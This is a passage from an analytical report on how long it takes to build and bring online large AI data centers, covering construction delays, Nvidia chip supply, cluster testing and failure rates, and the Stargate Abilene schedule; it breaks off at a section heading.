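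American buyers can also order from Chinese manufacturers. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that these manufacturers are relieving some of the worst shortages, and that xAI probably uses transformers or breakers from one of them, Sieyuan. Buying from them can save a lot of time, but it exposes the schedule to tariffs and trade restrictions.

### Nebius in New Jersey

DataOne, the developer of Nebius's New Jersey campus, used precast concrete and extensive prefabrication to build unusually fast. In March 2025, it planned to deliver the first 50 MW in four months, though it had never built a data center in the United States. The public targets were slightly less ambitious, at 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year.

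In June, a company executive leading the project posted that late deliveries from a few suppliers had delayed it by two months. In September, he said the 50 MW building was about to be ready, but satellite images showed workers installing only enough rooftop chillers for 25 MW. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that DataOne delivered the first 25 MW around October and the full 50 MW in January or February 2026.

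That makes 10 to 11 months instead of four. Late suppliers account for two of the six or seven extra months, and installing and commissioning equipment took most of the rest. The dates behind these figures are estimates based largely on when chillers appeared, so they could be off by some weeks.

Ten or eleven months is still faster than Sightline's 12 to 18 months, and the methods DataOne chose probably helped. But the four-month schedule left no time for a late delivery or a failed test. Nebius ended the year with about a quarter of the 100 MW it had expected.

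### Core Scientific in Denton

Core Scientific, a bitcoin-mining company that also hosts AI computers, had more ordinary problems at its campus in Denton, Texas. In late 2024, it planned to start delivering capacity to CoreWeave at its contracted sites, including Denton, by the end of June 2025.

A few months later, the company decided to expand Denton by 70 MW and reported that it had resolved several permitting problems. It also had to redesign some of the infrastructure after changes to Nvidia's GB200 systems. It now aimed to deliver 250 MW to CoreWeave by the end of 2025. In its second-quarter 2025 report, it blamed weather and construction for further delays. Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that an exploding transformer also contributed.

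Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that an experienced operator would have allowed for most of the delays at Denton in its schedule. That seems fair for rain and permits, but less so for the redesign, since a developer can't finalize the cooling before it knows what the chips need. On October 29, 2025, satellite images showed that several buildings still had no chillers. The two months left before the company's target date were too little time to install and commission them, and Knuhtsen and colleagues concluded that the company would miss the target.

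## Ordering and receiving the chips

A large order of AI chips usually arrives much sooner than a large electrical transformer. Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands of GPUs takes about half a year, whereas the average wait for a large transformer is 29 months. A company can therefore normally order chips during construction and have them by the time the building is ready. The chips may arrive late, however, if they are scarce or if they are a new product with faults.

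### From wafer to rack

Making a rack of AI chips from scratch takes about nine months. The figures below exclude any wait for factory capacity, and they are rough because manufacturers publish few of them.

| Stage | Rough duration |
|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 6 months or more |
| Processor wafers (at the same time as the memory) | 3 to 4 months |
| Advanced packaging | 1 to 2 months |
| Board and rack assembly | 1 month |
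| Rack testing | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Shipping by air | 1 week |

Processors are made on discs of silicon called wafers. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, builds the circuits in dozens of layers, and the wafer passes through many machines for each layer. More machines let TSMC process more wafers, but each wafer still takes months.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. The manufacturer makes the memory chips, thins them, stacks them and connects them through tiny vertical holes, and one bad layer can ruin the stack.

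In advanced packaging, TSMC or another company mounts the processor and its memory stacks on a shared base with very fine wiring. A finished processor therefore has to wait if even one stack is missing. Each Rubin, Nvidia's newest GPU, needs eight stacks, so a rack of 72 needs 576 (박, 2026, *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*).

Server makers then mount the chips on boards and slide the boards into a rack as trays. They test the whole rack under load because some faults appear only when the trays work together. Even a low fault rate per tray can leave many racks needing repairs. Nvidia's GB200 rack has 27 trays of processors and network switches. If each tray has a 99 percent chance of working, all 27 work in only 76 percent of racks (0.99^27).

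Buyers often wait less than nine months because Nvidia orders wafers and memory long before it knows who will get each chip. For Vera Rubin, Nvidia's current generation, one month passed between the first production rack and delivery to customers, according to 박.

Nvidia and the manufacturer Foxconn also plan to deliver containers that each hold seven racks, with the cooling equipment installed. Nvidia says this could cut the build time on a prepared site from about six months to as little as 14 days. But a gigawatt campus would need about 700 containers, assuming the roughly 350,000 GPUs per gigawatt that Nvidia expects at a campus in Portsmouth, Ohio.

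### What has been scarce

In 2023, advanced packaging was the stage of chip production in shortest supply. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said in September that the company could meet only about 80 percent of demand and that the shortage would last about 18 months. UBS analysts estimated that the wait for H100s fell from 8–11 months in late 2023 to 3–4 months in early 2024. TSMC could add packaging lines fairly quickly, but Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years.

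It is harder to tell which item was scarcest in 2025. Early in the year, it was working racks, because of the GB200's faults. In November, an analyst asked Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, whether the main bottleneck was power, financing, memory or chip factories. According to VectorShift's *2026 q3 summary*, he answered that all of them were constraints. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said around the same time that his company's problem was a lack of powered buildings, and that it could end up storing chips it couldn't plug in.

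Memory is the clearest shortage now. In August, Nvidia said in its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that memory prices had risen more than it expected and would rise further in 2027. It expected supply to limit its sales until at least the end of January 2028. In *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs*, Li (2026) reported that Nvidia was testing versions of its next GPU with much less memory.

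Nvidia has also lowered the specifications of the chips it now ships. Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026) compares two versions of the Rubin data sheet. The speed at which the GPU can read its memory fell from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second, and the speed of its links to other GPUs fell from 3.6 to 3.0. Nvidia did not announce the cut. It may have made the cut to ship on time, since memory makers can supply more stacks if the speed requirement is lower. The advertised peak calculation speed did not change, so a site's total in H100-equivalents wouldn't reveal the difference.

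### Who gets the chips first

In August, Nvidia said that customers' forecasts implied its sales would double in the next fiscal year, but that its suppliers could support growth of only about 70 percent. Nvidia raised the supply figure to 75 percent in November, according to *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026). If demand hasn't changed, Nvidia can meet about seven eighths of it (1.75 ÷ 2).

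When Nvidia can't fill every order, the shortage probably falls mainly on buyers without long-term contracts. If customers order 200,000 GPUs and Nvidia has 175,000, an eighth too few, it might first supply the 120,000 it has promised to its largest customers. The other buyers would then get 55,000 of the 80,000 they ordered, nearly a third less than they wanted.

Amazon has one of those long-term contracts, for 2 million more Nvidia GPUs between August 2026 and July 2028, or about 250,000 a quarter. Because chips arrive regularly, the wait for any one building depends mostly on how Amazon divides each delivery among its sites. If one site has no electricity yet, Amazon can send the racks to another. A company with a single site can't do that, and may have trouble keeping its place in line. Huang told investors in February 2024 that there was no point in allocating chips to a data center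 that wasn't ready.

Large buyers can also get better payment terms. Nvidia said it had given certain customers with strong credit more time to pay for big orders that ship over several quarters. A young cloud company is more likely to have to pay part of the price in advance, often with a chip loan.

Nvidia secures its own supplies in much the same way, by promising years of purchases and paying some suppliers in advance. Its supply commitments were $50.3 billion in October 2025, according to a filing reproduced by Boardroom Alpha. A year later they had apparently reached $390 billion, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said that suppliers could "take it to the bank", according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Rejects ‘AI Bubble’ After Record Q3 Results*. A memory maker is more willing to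 build a new production line if it already has a buyer for the output. These promises also leave less memory and packaging for smaller chip companies.

Even a buyer who is first in line can't get a gigawatt of the newest chips all at once. At the start of December 2026, Nvidia was shipping a little over 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month, or about 72,000 GPUs. At that rate, a gigawatt campus would need all of Nvidia's Vera Rubin output for about five months, and the 4.25 GW planned at Portsmouth would need it for 21 months. Output is rising, and a buyer can fill part of the campus with Blackwell, the previous generation, which still made up most of Nvidia's sales in the autumn. But companies have to plan for deliveries spread over many months, which suits a campus that opens one building at a time.

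Google and Amazon can avoid Nvidia's queue by designing their own chips, the TPU and Trainium. Controlling both the chips and the buildings makes it easier to have them ready at the same time. But they still need advanced chip factories, packaging and high-bandwidth memory, so a memory shortage affects them too. Amazon's order for 2 million GPUs suggests that its own chips can't meet all its needs.

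### The GB200's faults

In May 2024, Huang told investors that customers would have data centers running on Blackwell chips by the fourth quarter. Blackwell's main product for large clusters was the GB200 rack, a liquid-cooled cabinet with 72 GPUs.

The first problem was in the Blackwell chip itself. In August 2024, Nvidia said it had changed one of the masks, the stencils for printing circuits onto the wafer, because too few of the chips worked. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, later said the flaw was entirely the company's fault.

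In January 2025, The Information reported that early racks overheated and had faulty connections between chips, and that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had cut some of their orders. Microsoft had planned to put at least 50,000 Blackwell chips in a data center in Phoenix, but as the delays grew, OpenAI asked it for older Hopper chips instead. In May, the Financial Times reported that suppliers had fixed the overheating, leaks and connection faults and were shipping more racks. By then, large deployments were roughly half a year behind the date Huang had given.

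A finished building can't always use older chips until the new ones arrive. Many Hopper servers are air-cooled and draw about a third as much power per rack as GB200s, so a hall designed for GB200s may have too few fans and too little floor space for them. For developers who were still building, the details of the new rack kept changing, and Core Scientific had to redesign part of its Denton campus as a result.

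In Nvidia's August 2026 call, Huang said that building the first generation of these racks had been "very challenging". Nvidia had changed the chip, the cooling and the way 72 GPUs connect, all in one product.

### Vera Rubin and the next new rack

Vera Rubin has kept to its schedule much better. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers* reported early in 2026 that Nvidia had promised production shipments in the second half of the year. Some observers doubted this, but *Supply chain dismisses Vera Rubin doubts, sees ramp from 3Q26* (Lee, 2026) reported that suppliers expected sales to climb from the third quarter. Production shipments began in August. Nvidia had forecast that Vera Rubin would bring in about 20 percent of its data center revenue that quarter, and it brought in about 19 percent, or $20 billion.

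The rack design is probably the main reason. Vera Rubin uses the third generation of the 72-GPU design, so server makers already knew how to assemble and cool it. Nvidia has also removed the cables from inside the trays, so there are fewer connections to get wrong.

Most of this evidence comes from Nvidia and its suppliers, and shipments don't prove that customers can use the racks. Nvidia names five cloud companies with racks running, including Microsoft and Oracle, but doesn't give the size of their clusters. It is too early to say whether Vera Rubin has also avoided the problems the GB200 had after delivery.

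The GB200's problems are more likely to recur with Kyber, Nvidia's next rack design. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, described rumors in July that Kyber would slip from 2027 to 2028. Tu (2026), in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*, reported that Nvidia denied them. In November, Nvidia said its plans were on track. Still, a developer who expects Kyber racks in 2027 would be wise to design halls that can also take Vera Rubin racks.

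### The cost of waiting

Ideally, chips arrive just as the building is ready for them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the cost of one building at the site, with 103 MW of IT power, at $3.9 billion including its chips. If the owner writes this off evenly over five years, each idle month costs $65 million ($3.9 billion ÷ 60).

This overstates the loss, because the building will outlast its first chips. The next table assumes that servers and network equipment make up about two thirds of the cost (Epoch AI's general estimate), that everything else lasts 20 years, and that the owner borrows at 6 percent.

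| | Cost | Lifetime | Lost value per idle month | Interest per month | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and network | $2.7 billion | 5 years | $45 million | $14 million | $59 million |
| Building, power and cooling | $1.2 billion | 20 years | $5 million | $6 million | $11 million |

If the chips are in place but the electricity is late, both rows apply and the delay costs about $70 million a month. If the building has power but the chips have been neither delivered nor paid for, the delay costs about $11 million a month, so companies waiting for power order their chips late.

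The table leaves out the income the building would have earned, which the owner loses in both cases. An AI lab might also care more about starting a training run a month sooner than about $70 million. When chips are scarce, a company that puts off its order to save money could lose its place in the queue and wait much longer than a month.

Chips also don't lose value as steadily as the table assumes. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Confirms Vera Rubin Launch In Q3 With Volume Ramp by Q4* reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said in 2026 that the price of renting an H100 had risen 20 percent since the start of the year. The H100 was about four years old by then. Nvidia benefits when customers believe its chips hold their value, but higher rents are plausible during a shortage. A chip that spent a month in storage in 2026 may therefore have lost little resale value, although its owner missed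 a month of unusually high rent.

The loss could be much larger once supply catches up with demand. Nvidia claims that Vera Rubin can train a model with a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell. If that is roughly right, filling a campus with older chips greatly reduces the computing it can do with a fixed amount of power. A company that expects electricity in 2028 would usually do better to reserve chips for that year than to buy them in 2026 and store them.

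Timing mistakes are also becoming more expensive. Huang said in August that a gigawatt data center now costs about $60 billion, up from $30 billion about five years earlier. At that price, 103 MW would cost $6.2 billion. Spread evenly over five years, an idle month would cost $103 million instead of $65 million.

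## Network installation, testing and the first training run

A hall full of working servers can't yet train a large model. In each training step, every GPU does part of the calculation, and the GPUs then exchange results before any of them can start the next step. If a step normally takes 20 seconds and one slow GPU takes 22, the others wait two seconds. If one GPU fails, the whole job usually stops and restarts from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model.

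Technicians have to find the few faulty parts among hundreds of thousands and repair or remove them. Most tests take hours, but the repairs can take weeks.

### Installing and connecting the racks

Technicians roll the racks into place, connect them to power and coolant, check for leaks and switch them on. They then link the racks with optical fiber through several layers of switches. *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster* (Kennedy, 2024), a tour sponsored by the server maker Supermicro, describes the wiring at Colossus 1. Each server held eight GPUs and had nine network links, so 100,000 GPUs needed about 112,500 links, not counting links between switches. Workers cut every fiber run to length and labeled it.

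*From bare metal to a 70B model* describes in unusual detail what went wrong when Imbue, an AI company, set up 4,088 H100s in 511 servers with help from Dell and the cloud company Voltage Park. At first, the network's control software couldn't detect its 320 switches. A mistake in the top layer of the wiring plan also produced eight unconnected networks. After workers rewired the network, almost every switch port reported overheating before it had carried any data, because hot air was flowing back through gaps between the switches.

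About 10 percent of the servers failed to start when Imbue installed their operating systems. Most had physical faults, such as miswired cables or dead power supplies. Some servers rejected the security certificates they needed to download software because their clocks were so wrong. Upgrading the firmware, the software built into each device, on only half the cluster could corrupt the network controller's records and force the team to restart the control software on every switch.

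### Testing servers, links and groups

Engineers first test each server alone with a real GPU workload. At Imbue, many servers failed this test. Technicians fixed most of the GPU errors by sliding out each 200-pound server, removing the GPUs and putting them back in. They also had to reseat internal cables in about a quarter of the servers.

Links are harder to test because many faults appear only under load. Some of Imbue's links kept switching between working and broken only when carrying data, so the team wrote a program that pushed as much data as possible through every port at once. Most ports exceeded 97 percent of theoretical capacity, and some switches crashed. The team disabled the ports that failed or set them aside for repair.

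The next tests cover collective communication, in which a group of GPUs exchanges data. In an "all-reduce", for example, the GPUs add up their results and each receives the total. Engineers start with the GPUs in one server, then add neighboring servers on the same switch, and then larger groups. When ByteDance diagnoses faults, it runs the single-server test and then the same-switch test, according to *MegaScale* (2024).

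When a group of servers fails, it often isn't clear which server caused it. Imbue would split a failing group of 48 into six groups of eight and run a small job on each, then regroup the same servers into eight groups of six and repeat the test. If one group failed in each round, the faulty server was usually the one in both groups. This method takes 14 small jobs instead of 48 separate tests. Some faults take longer to appear, and Imbue's test for random stalls could run for 12 to 24 hours.

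A server can pass all these tests and still be slow. *Guard* (2026) calls such machines "grey nodes". Standard communication tests often last only a few seconds, and the software can hide a weak link by routing data around it. ByteDance had to compare its machines' timings during real training to find that about 0.5 percent of them were much slower than the rest.

Other faults appear only at full scale, so tests on part of the cluster miss them. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Meta ran Nvidia's standard communication software on more than about 64,000 GPUs, so many tried to connect at once that some connections failed without an error message. At 96,000 GPUs, setting up communication took more than four minutes each time a job started. Meta rewrote the software and made this step up to 11 times faster.

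Companies can find some of these problems before the cluster exists. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta used ordinary processors to simulate a job on 100,000 GPUs. One coordination step took 9 seconds in the simulation. Engineers cut it to 0.7 seconds, and it later took the same time on the real GPUs. Companies can run this kind of test during construction, so it doesn't have to delay the finish date.

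### Burn-in, storage tests and a trial run

Burn-in means running new servers and links under heavy load so that weak parts fail before training starts. Reflection AI tests every new or repaired server for 2 to 2.5 hours by stressing its processors and connections, and also tests whole racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Both clusters used for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, also needed burn-in. Engineers found loose cables and servers listed in the wrong order in the communication software (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025).

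Burn-in doesn't catch every defect. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that training works chips so hard that it can expose defects that factory stress tests would probably miss.

Storage needs its own test because thousands of servers may read or write at once. A full checkpoint of Reflection's Beam model was 7.7 terabytes. Loading it through a shared 10-gigabit connection, like the one Imbue found too slow for its cluster, would take 1.7 hours. Reflection's storage was much faster, and its trainer usually started up in about four minutes. Engineers have to test storage with realistic checkpoints because copying a few small files wouldn't reveal such delays.

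The last test is a trial training run. Before using its full cluster, Reflection ran the final software on fewer GPUs and compared the model's error, time per step and peak memory use with its predictions. A trial can also reveal electrical problems. Some of Imbue's servers had voltage trouble only when their GPUs, network cards, processors and disks were all busy at once, which typically happened only in training. The Colossus team found that sudden swings in power demand were straining the system and added batteries to smooth them.

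Repairs can take much longer than the tests. Imbue's rule of thumb for new hardware is that 3 percent of servers break every week. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has 12,500 servers. If 10 percent don't start, technicians face 1,250 repairs, and another 54 servers break each day. A team could clear the backlog in about four weeks if it repaired 100 servers a day, but would need more than six months at 60 a day. These figures may be too pessimistic for racks that the manufacturer has already tested, but they show why a large site needs many technicians and spare parts.

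### How often a large job stops

If each of N chips fails independently at a rate of r per hour, the average time between interruptions is:

time between interruptions = 1 ÷ (N × r)

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a Meta training job on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about 78 percent of them from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Over 21.2 million GPU-hours, that is about 2.0 × 10^-5 interruptions per GPU-hour. At that rate, a single GPU would cause an interruption once in nearly six years, but a job on 10,000 GPUs would be interrupted every 5.1 hours and a job on 100,000 every 30 minutes.

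The table applies the same formula to two newer measurements. The second row assumes eight GPUs per server.

| Training job | Chips | Interruptions | Rate per chip-hour | Interval at 10,000 chips | Interval at 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | 2.0 × 10^-5 | 5.1 hours | 30 minutes |
| Salpekar and colleagues | About 32,000 | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | 1.2 × 10^-5 | 8.3 hours | 50 minutes |
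| Beam | 6,144 | 103 in 20.2 days | 3.5 × 10^-5 | 2.9 hours | 17 minutes |

Beam trained on much newer chips than Llama 3, but its training job stopped more often relative to the job's size. Newer hardware therefore doesn't guarantee fewer failures, at least in its first year or two.

The formula can also underestimate how often failures occur. Meta's rate at 32,000 GPUs implies a failure every 50 minutes at 100,000, but Salpekar and colleagues report one every 18 minutes. They don't explain the gap. One likely reason is that Meta ran the smaller job repeatedly and had already removed many bad machines from it.

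A few bad servers can make a new cluster much less reliable. Meta identified 1.2 percent of the servers in one of its research clusters as "lemons" that failed repeatedly. Detecting and removing such servers cut the failure rate of large jobs from 14 to 4 percent, according to *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024).

Suppose 150 of the 12,500 servers in a new cluster are defective and each fail every two days, while the rest fail at the Llama 3 rate. The defective servers cause 75 interruptions a day and the rest cause 47, so the job stops every 12 minutes. If burn-in finds the defective servers and they are removed, the job stops every 31 minutes, so removing about 1 percent of the servers more than doubles the time between interruptions.

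### Checkpoints and spares

Each interruption delays training by the time it takes to restart, plus the time needed to redo any work since the last checkpoint. On average, a failure comes halfway between two checkpoints. If restarting takes 10 minutes and the job saves a checkpoint every 20 minutes, each failure delays training by about 20 minutes.

At Llama 3's failure rate, a job on 10,000 chips would lose 20 minutes in every 5.1 hours and spend 93 percent of its time on useful training. A job on 100,000 chips would lose 20 minutes in every 30 minutes, leaving only a third of its time for useful training. Saving a checkpoint every 4 minutes would raise the useful share to 60 percent. With the lemons still in the cluster, the job would still lose 12 minutes per failure, but it would fail every 12 minutes on average. It would make some progress because failures come at irregular intervals,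 but it would waste more than half its time.

Spare servers shorten the restart. Meta found that getting replacements from its general pool could take up to five minutes, and that keeping a few on standby greatly reduced the wait. Imbue recommends having 10 to 20 percent more machines than a run needs. Reflection uses 16 of the 18 servers in each rack for the main job and gives the other two less important work until the main job needs them. Spares also let a company start training while technicians are still repairing some machines.

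After a restart, a job may take a while to regain full speed. Beam's training usually resumed within 10 minutes, but took about 50 minutes more to get back to 95 percent of its normal speed. In 19 cases, it crashed again before it fully recovered. If a job on 100,000 chips recovered just as slowly and failed every 17 to 30 minutes, it would rarely reach full speed.

Meta has tested a way to continue training after a failure without restarting the whole job. Salpekar and colleagues divided about 98,000 H100 GPUs into 12 groups, each holding a complete copy of the model. When one group failed, the other 11 continued without it. Each failure stalled the whole job for about 3 minutes instead of 10. Meta estimated that this would raise the useful share of training time from 44 to 80 percent.

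That estimate depends on one short test in which engineers deliberately shut down a group. They checked the effect on the model's quality with only 256 GPUs. The large test was still worth doing because it revealed a software bug and a delay in a system that smooths power demand, which together caused half of the 3-minute stall.

Better networks should also help. A broken link can crash a whole job even if every GPU is healthy, according to *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025). OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) introduces MRC, a network protocol developed with Microsoft, Nvidia and three other chip companies. MRC spreads each transfer over hundreds of paths, so data can take another route when a link breaks. Converge Digest's *Multipath Reliable Connection MRC Redesigns Ethernet for 100000 GPU AI Clusters*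 reports that MRC is already in use at Abilene and Microsoft's Fairwater, and the design can support about 131,000 GPUs.

At around 10,000 GPUs, companies lose little training time to interruptions. ByteDance restarted one job over 100 times in several weeks on more than 10,000 GPUs, but still spent over 90 percent of the time on useful training. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 97 percent for a later three-month job on 9,600 GPUs.

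The worst remaining faults produce no error message. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find GPUs that were making wrong calculations. In Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, seven servers caused 37 interruptions of this kind, and engineers took several hours to several days to trace the causes.

### Linking several buildings

Meta's cluster of 98,000 GPUs occupied four buildings. A message between buildings took about 30 times as long as one within a rack, so Meta kept each of its 12 groups of GPUs, which exchanged data constantly within the group, in a single building. The groups exchanged results with each other only once per training step, or about every 20 seconds.

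Linking buildings adds fiber and another layer of switches to install and test, but it doesn't have to delay the first run. Meta designed its network so that it could add buildings over time. A company can start training in the first building and expand the job later, if its software allows the number of GPUs to change.

Separate campuses need much longer fiber routes, but capacity is a bigger problem than distance. Light takes about half a millisecond to travel 100 kilometers through fiber, which hardly matters in a 20-second training step. A model with 2 trillion parameters, at two bytes each, produces 4 terabytes of results to exchange per step, and sending that in 5 seconds takes sixteen 400-gigabit links in each direction. A company building two campuses can afford the equipment, so the main risk to the schedule is probably that the fiber route won't be built in time.

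### When a cluster is "operational"

Companies may call a cluster operational when the first job runs, when the customer accepts it, or when it can sustain a training run at full scale. The table gives rough estimates for a cluster of about 100,000 chips, assuming the racks, power and cooling all arrive on time. These estimates are judgments based on a handful of cases, since companies rarely publish all three dates.

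| Meaning | What has to work | Likely timing |
|---|---|---|
| First job runs | Some of the servers and part of the network | Up to 3 weeks after the first rack |
| Delivered to the customer | The servers in the contract, which have passed acceptance tests | 1 to 3 months after the first rack |
| Full-scale run is stable | All the planned chips, in one job that loses little time to failures | 1 to 3 months after delivery |

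The first training job can run very early. xAI has said that Colossus took 19 days to go from first rack to training. Imbue trained on 100 to 200 servers while many of their network links were still faulty.

Delivery takes longer because the contract covers all the servers, including those that failed at first. The repair example above suggests about a month for a well-staffed site, on top of rack installation. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* allows six months between the end of construction and full operation for buildings at Shackelford, another Stargate site near Abilene, but that includes commissioning and any wait for racks.

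These times may be getting shorter. Microsoft told investors that in the year to June 2026 it had nearly halved the time between receiving new GPUs and putting them into service in its largest regions. It didn't give the number of days, and many of those GPUs probably serve users rather than train models.

The date when a full-scale run becomes stable is the closest to the end of lead time, but it is the hardest to determine because engineers often fix the cluster while the first big run is under way. During the first 80 percent of Beam's training steps, about 73 percent of the time went to useful work. Reflection then restarted the job with a batch of fixes, and the figure rose to 92 percent. The team behind Salamandra, a family of open models, started training on a cluster that had not yet entered regular service. According to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), this made faulty GPUs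 more likely and sometimes forced the team to stop for maintenance.

Until the full cluster is stable, a company can run ten jobs on 10,000 chips each, so that a failure stops only one of them. In the example with a checkpoint every 20 minutes, each job would spend 93 percent of its time on useful training, compared with a third for one job on all 100,000 chips. The cluster can therefore be used for valuable research, or to train smaller models, months before it can reliably train the large model it was built for.

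## The Stargate sites

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at its campus in Abilene, Texas, while parts of the campus were still under construction. According to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*, Oracle co-CEO Clay Magouyrk mentioned the training run on an earnings call in September 2026. By then, Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings.

Abilene is the first site in Stargate, a $500 billion plan by OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank to build data centers for OpenAI. Lancium provides land with a power connection, the developer Crusoe constructs the buildings, and Oracle owns the chips. No other Stargate site is known to be running yet, so only Abilene has a nearly complete schedule.

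### Abilene's schedule

Land clearing at Stargate's Abilene site began on May 31, 2024, according to Epoch AI, months before President Donald Trump announced the project in January 2025. The first building was running by late September 2025, eight months after the announcement and about 16 months after clearing began. *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that developers had first planned the site for mining cryptocurrency. It had a 200 MW substation from 2022, and Lancium also provided a 1.2 GW grid connection, according to Crusoe (2025).

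OpenAI was the intended user of the site before the project was called Stargate. Data Center Dynamics reported that Oracle originally planned to lease the site and sublease it to Microsoft for OpenAI's use. The lead time therefore probably starts in the spring of 2024 or earlier, when one of these companies committed the money for the first two buildings.

The table counts from the start of land clearing. Most of the dates are Epoch AI's estimates.

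| Date | Milestone | Months since clearing began | IT power running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 200 MW substation in place | — | — |
| May 31, 2024 | Crews start clearing land for Buildings 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 |
| March 2025 | Crusoe announces the start of work on six more buildings | 10 | 0 |
| June 2025 | Oracle starts delivering racks | 12 | 0 |
| September 26, 2025 | Building 1 in operation | 16 | 103 MW |
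| November 2025 | Crusoe completes the frame of the eighth building | 18 | 103 MW |
| December 24, 2025 | Building 2 in operation | 19 | 206 MW |
| May 23, 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 in operation (estimate) | 24 | 412 MW |
| September 10, 2026 | Oracle reports that it has delivered six buildings | 27 | 618 MW |
| November 1, 2026 | Buildings 7 and 8 in operation (estimate) | 29 | 824 MW |

Oracle's *Abilene, Texas Data Center* puts the time from the start of construction to the first AI workloads at less than a year. Crusoe says construction began in June 2024 and the first racks arrived in June 2025, so Oracle's figure can be correct only if a few racks were running within weeks of arrival. Filling the first building took another three months, and filling the campus took more than a year after that.

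### What the buildings waited for

Buildings 1 and 2 didn't have to wait for a new substation. Epoch AI judges that the existing one, expanded in 2024, could power both. Their combined facility power is about 288 MW, so the expansion or the first on-site gas turbines probably supplied whatever exceeded the substation's original capacity.

Building 1 already had its chillers when the racks began to arrive in late June 2025, so crews spent the last three months finishing the halls and installing about 50,000 GPUs. Building 2 was further behind. A satellite image from late September shows rows of parked cars beside Building 1, but trucks and construction equipment beside Building 2.

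The other six buildings needed a second substation, with a capacity of 1 GW. In mid-January 2026, the substation looked nearly finished and Building 3 seemed to have all its power and cooling equipment. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete by March 24. On April 17, Epoch AI reported that Abilene was operating at 0.6 GW of facility power, with four buildings running.

That was wrong. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which matched the IT power of the first two buildings alone. Epoch AI then halved its estimate to about 0.3 GW of facility power, according to its *Changelog*. It also moved its dates for Buildings 3 and 4 from the start of April to late May, and for Buildings 7 and 8 from July to November.

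Oracle's deliveries suggest that even late May may have been slightly early. Constellation Research quotes Magouyrk's figure of 131,000 GPUs delivered to Abilene from June to August, 1.9 times as many as in the previous quarter, which implies about 69,000 from March to May. The total is about 200,000 GPUs, which is what Buildings 3 to 6 would hold at 50,000 each. Buildings 3 and 4 needed 100,000 of these, so they were probably only about two thirds full at the end of May.

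Racks were therefore the last thing to arrive in Buildings 3 and 4, but the reason is unclear. Oracle's deliveries to all its AI customers nearly tripled between the spring and the summer, so racks may have been scarce in the spring. Oracle may also have held them back until the halls or the substation were ready. Knowing when the new substation first supplied power would help settle this, but the satellite images show only that it looked complete by late July.

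The evidence is clearer for the last four buildings, where fit-out accounted for most of the wait. Crusoe finished the frame of the eighth building in November 2025, according to w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas* (2025). In March 2026, Building 6 still had no chillers. All four buildings had roofs by late July, but crews were still working inside them. Even Building 4, which had a roof by late September 2025, took about eight more months to start operating, compared with Epoch AI's default assumption of five months.

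### The mid-2026 target

In March 2025, Crusoe expected to complete all eight buildings by mid-2026. If the last two started operating on November 1, they were about four months late, and the second phase took 19 or 20 months instead of 15.

The target may have referred to an earlier milestone, however. The law firm Husch Blackwell, which advised Crusoe on the project, described mid-2026 as the date for energizing the second phase. Crusoe had also planned to energize the first phase by a target date, in the first half of 2025. Crusoe (2025) later reported that it had energized both buildings within a year of starting construction, which would roughly meet that target, although Building 2 wasn't fully running until December.

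In early March 2026, Oracle said that Abilene was on schedule and that any claim of a delay was inaccurate. Later that month, Crusoe (2026) said it expected to complete the site by the end of 2026. This extended Crusoe's own schedule by up to six months, regardless of what Oracle's contract with OpenAI required.

The November date for Buildings 7 and 8 is an extrapolation, and neither Oracle nor Crusoe appears to have confirmed it. Building 8 looked about the same on March 24, 2026 as Building 3 had in an image from the previous September. Epoch AI assumed that Building 3 started operating seven months after that image, and that Building 8 would take as long. But Epoch AI now puts Building 3's start in late May, eight months after the image. The same method would give late November for Building 8, so the campus may have taken closer to 30 months than 29.

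Having buildings in operation is also a lesser milestone than running a training job at full scale. Crusoe designed the campus to connect hundreds of thousands of GPUs in a single network. Training GPT-6 Astra could have used at most the first six buildings, or three quarters of the planned capacity.

### The expansion that Microsoft took over

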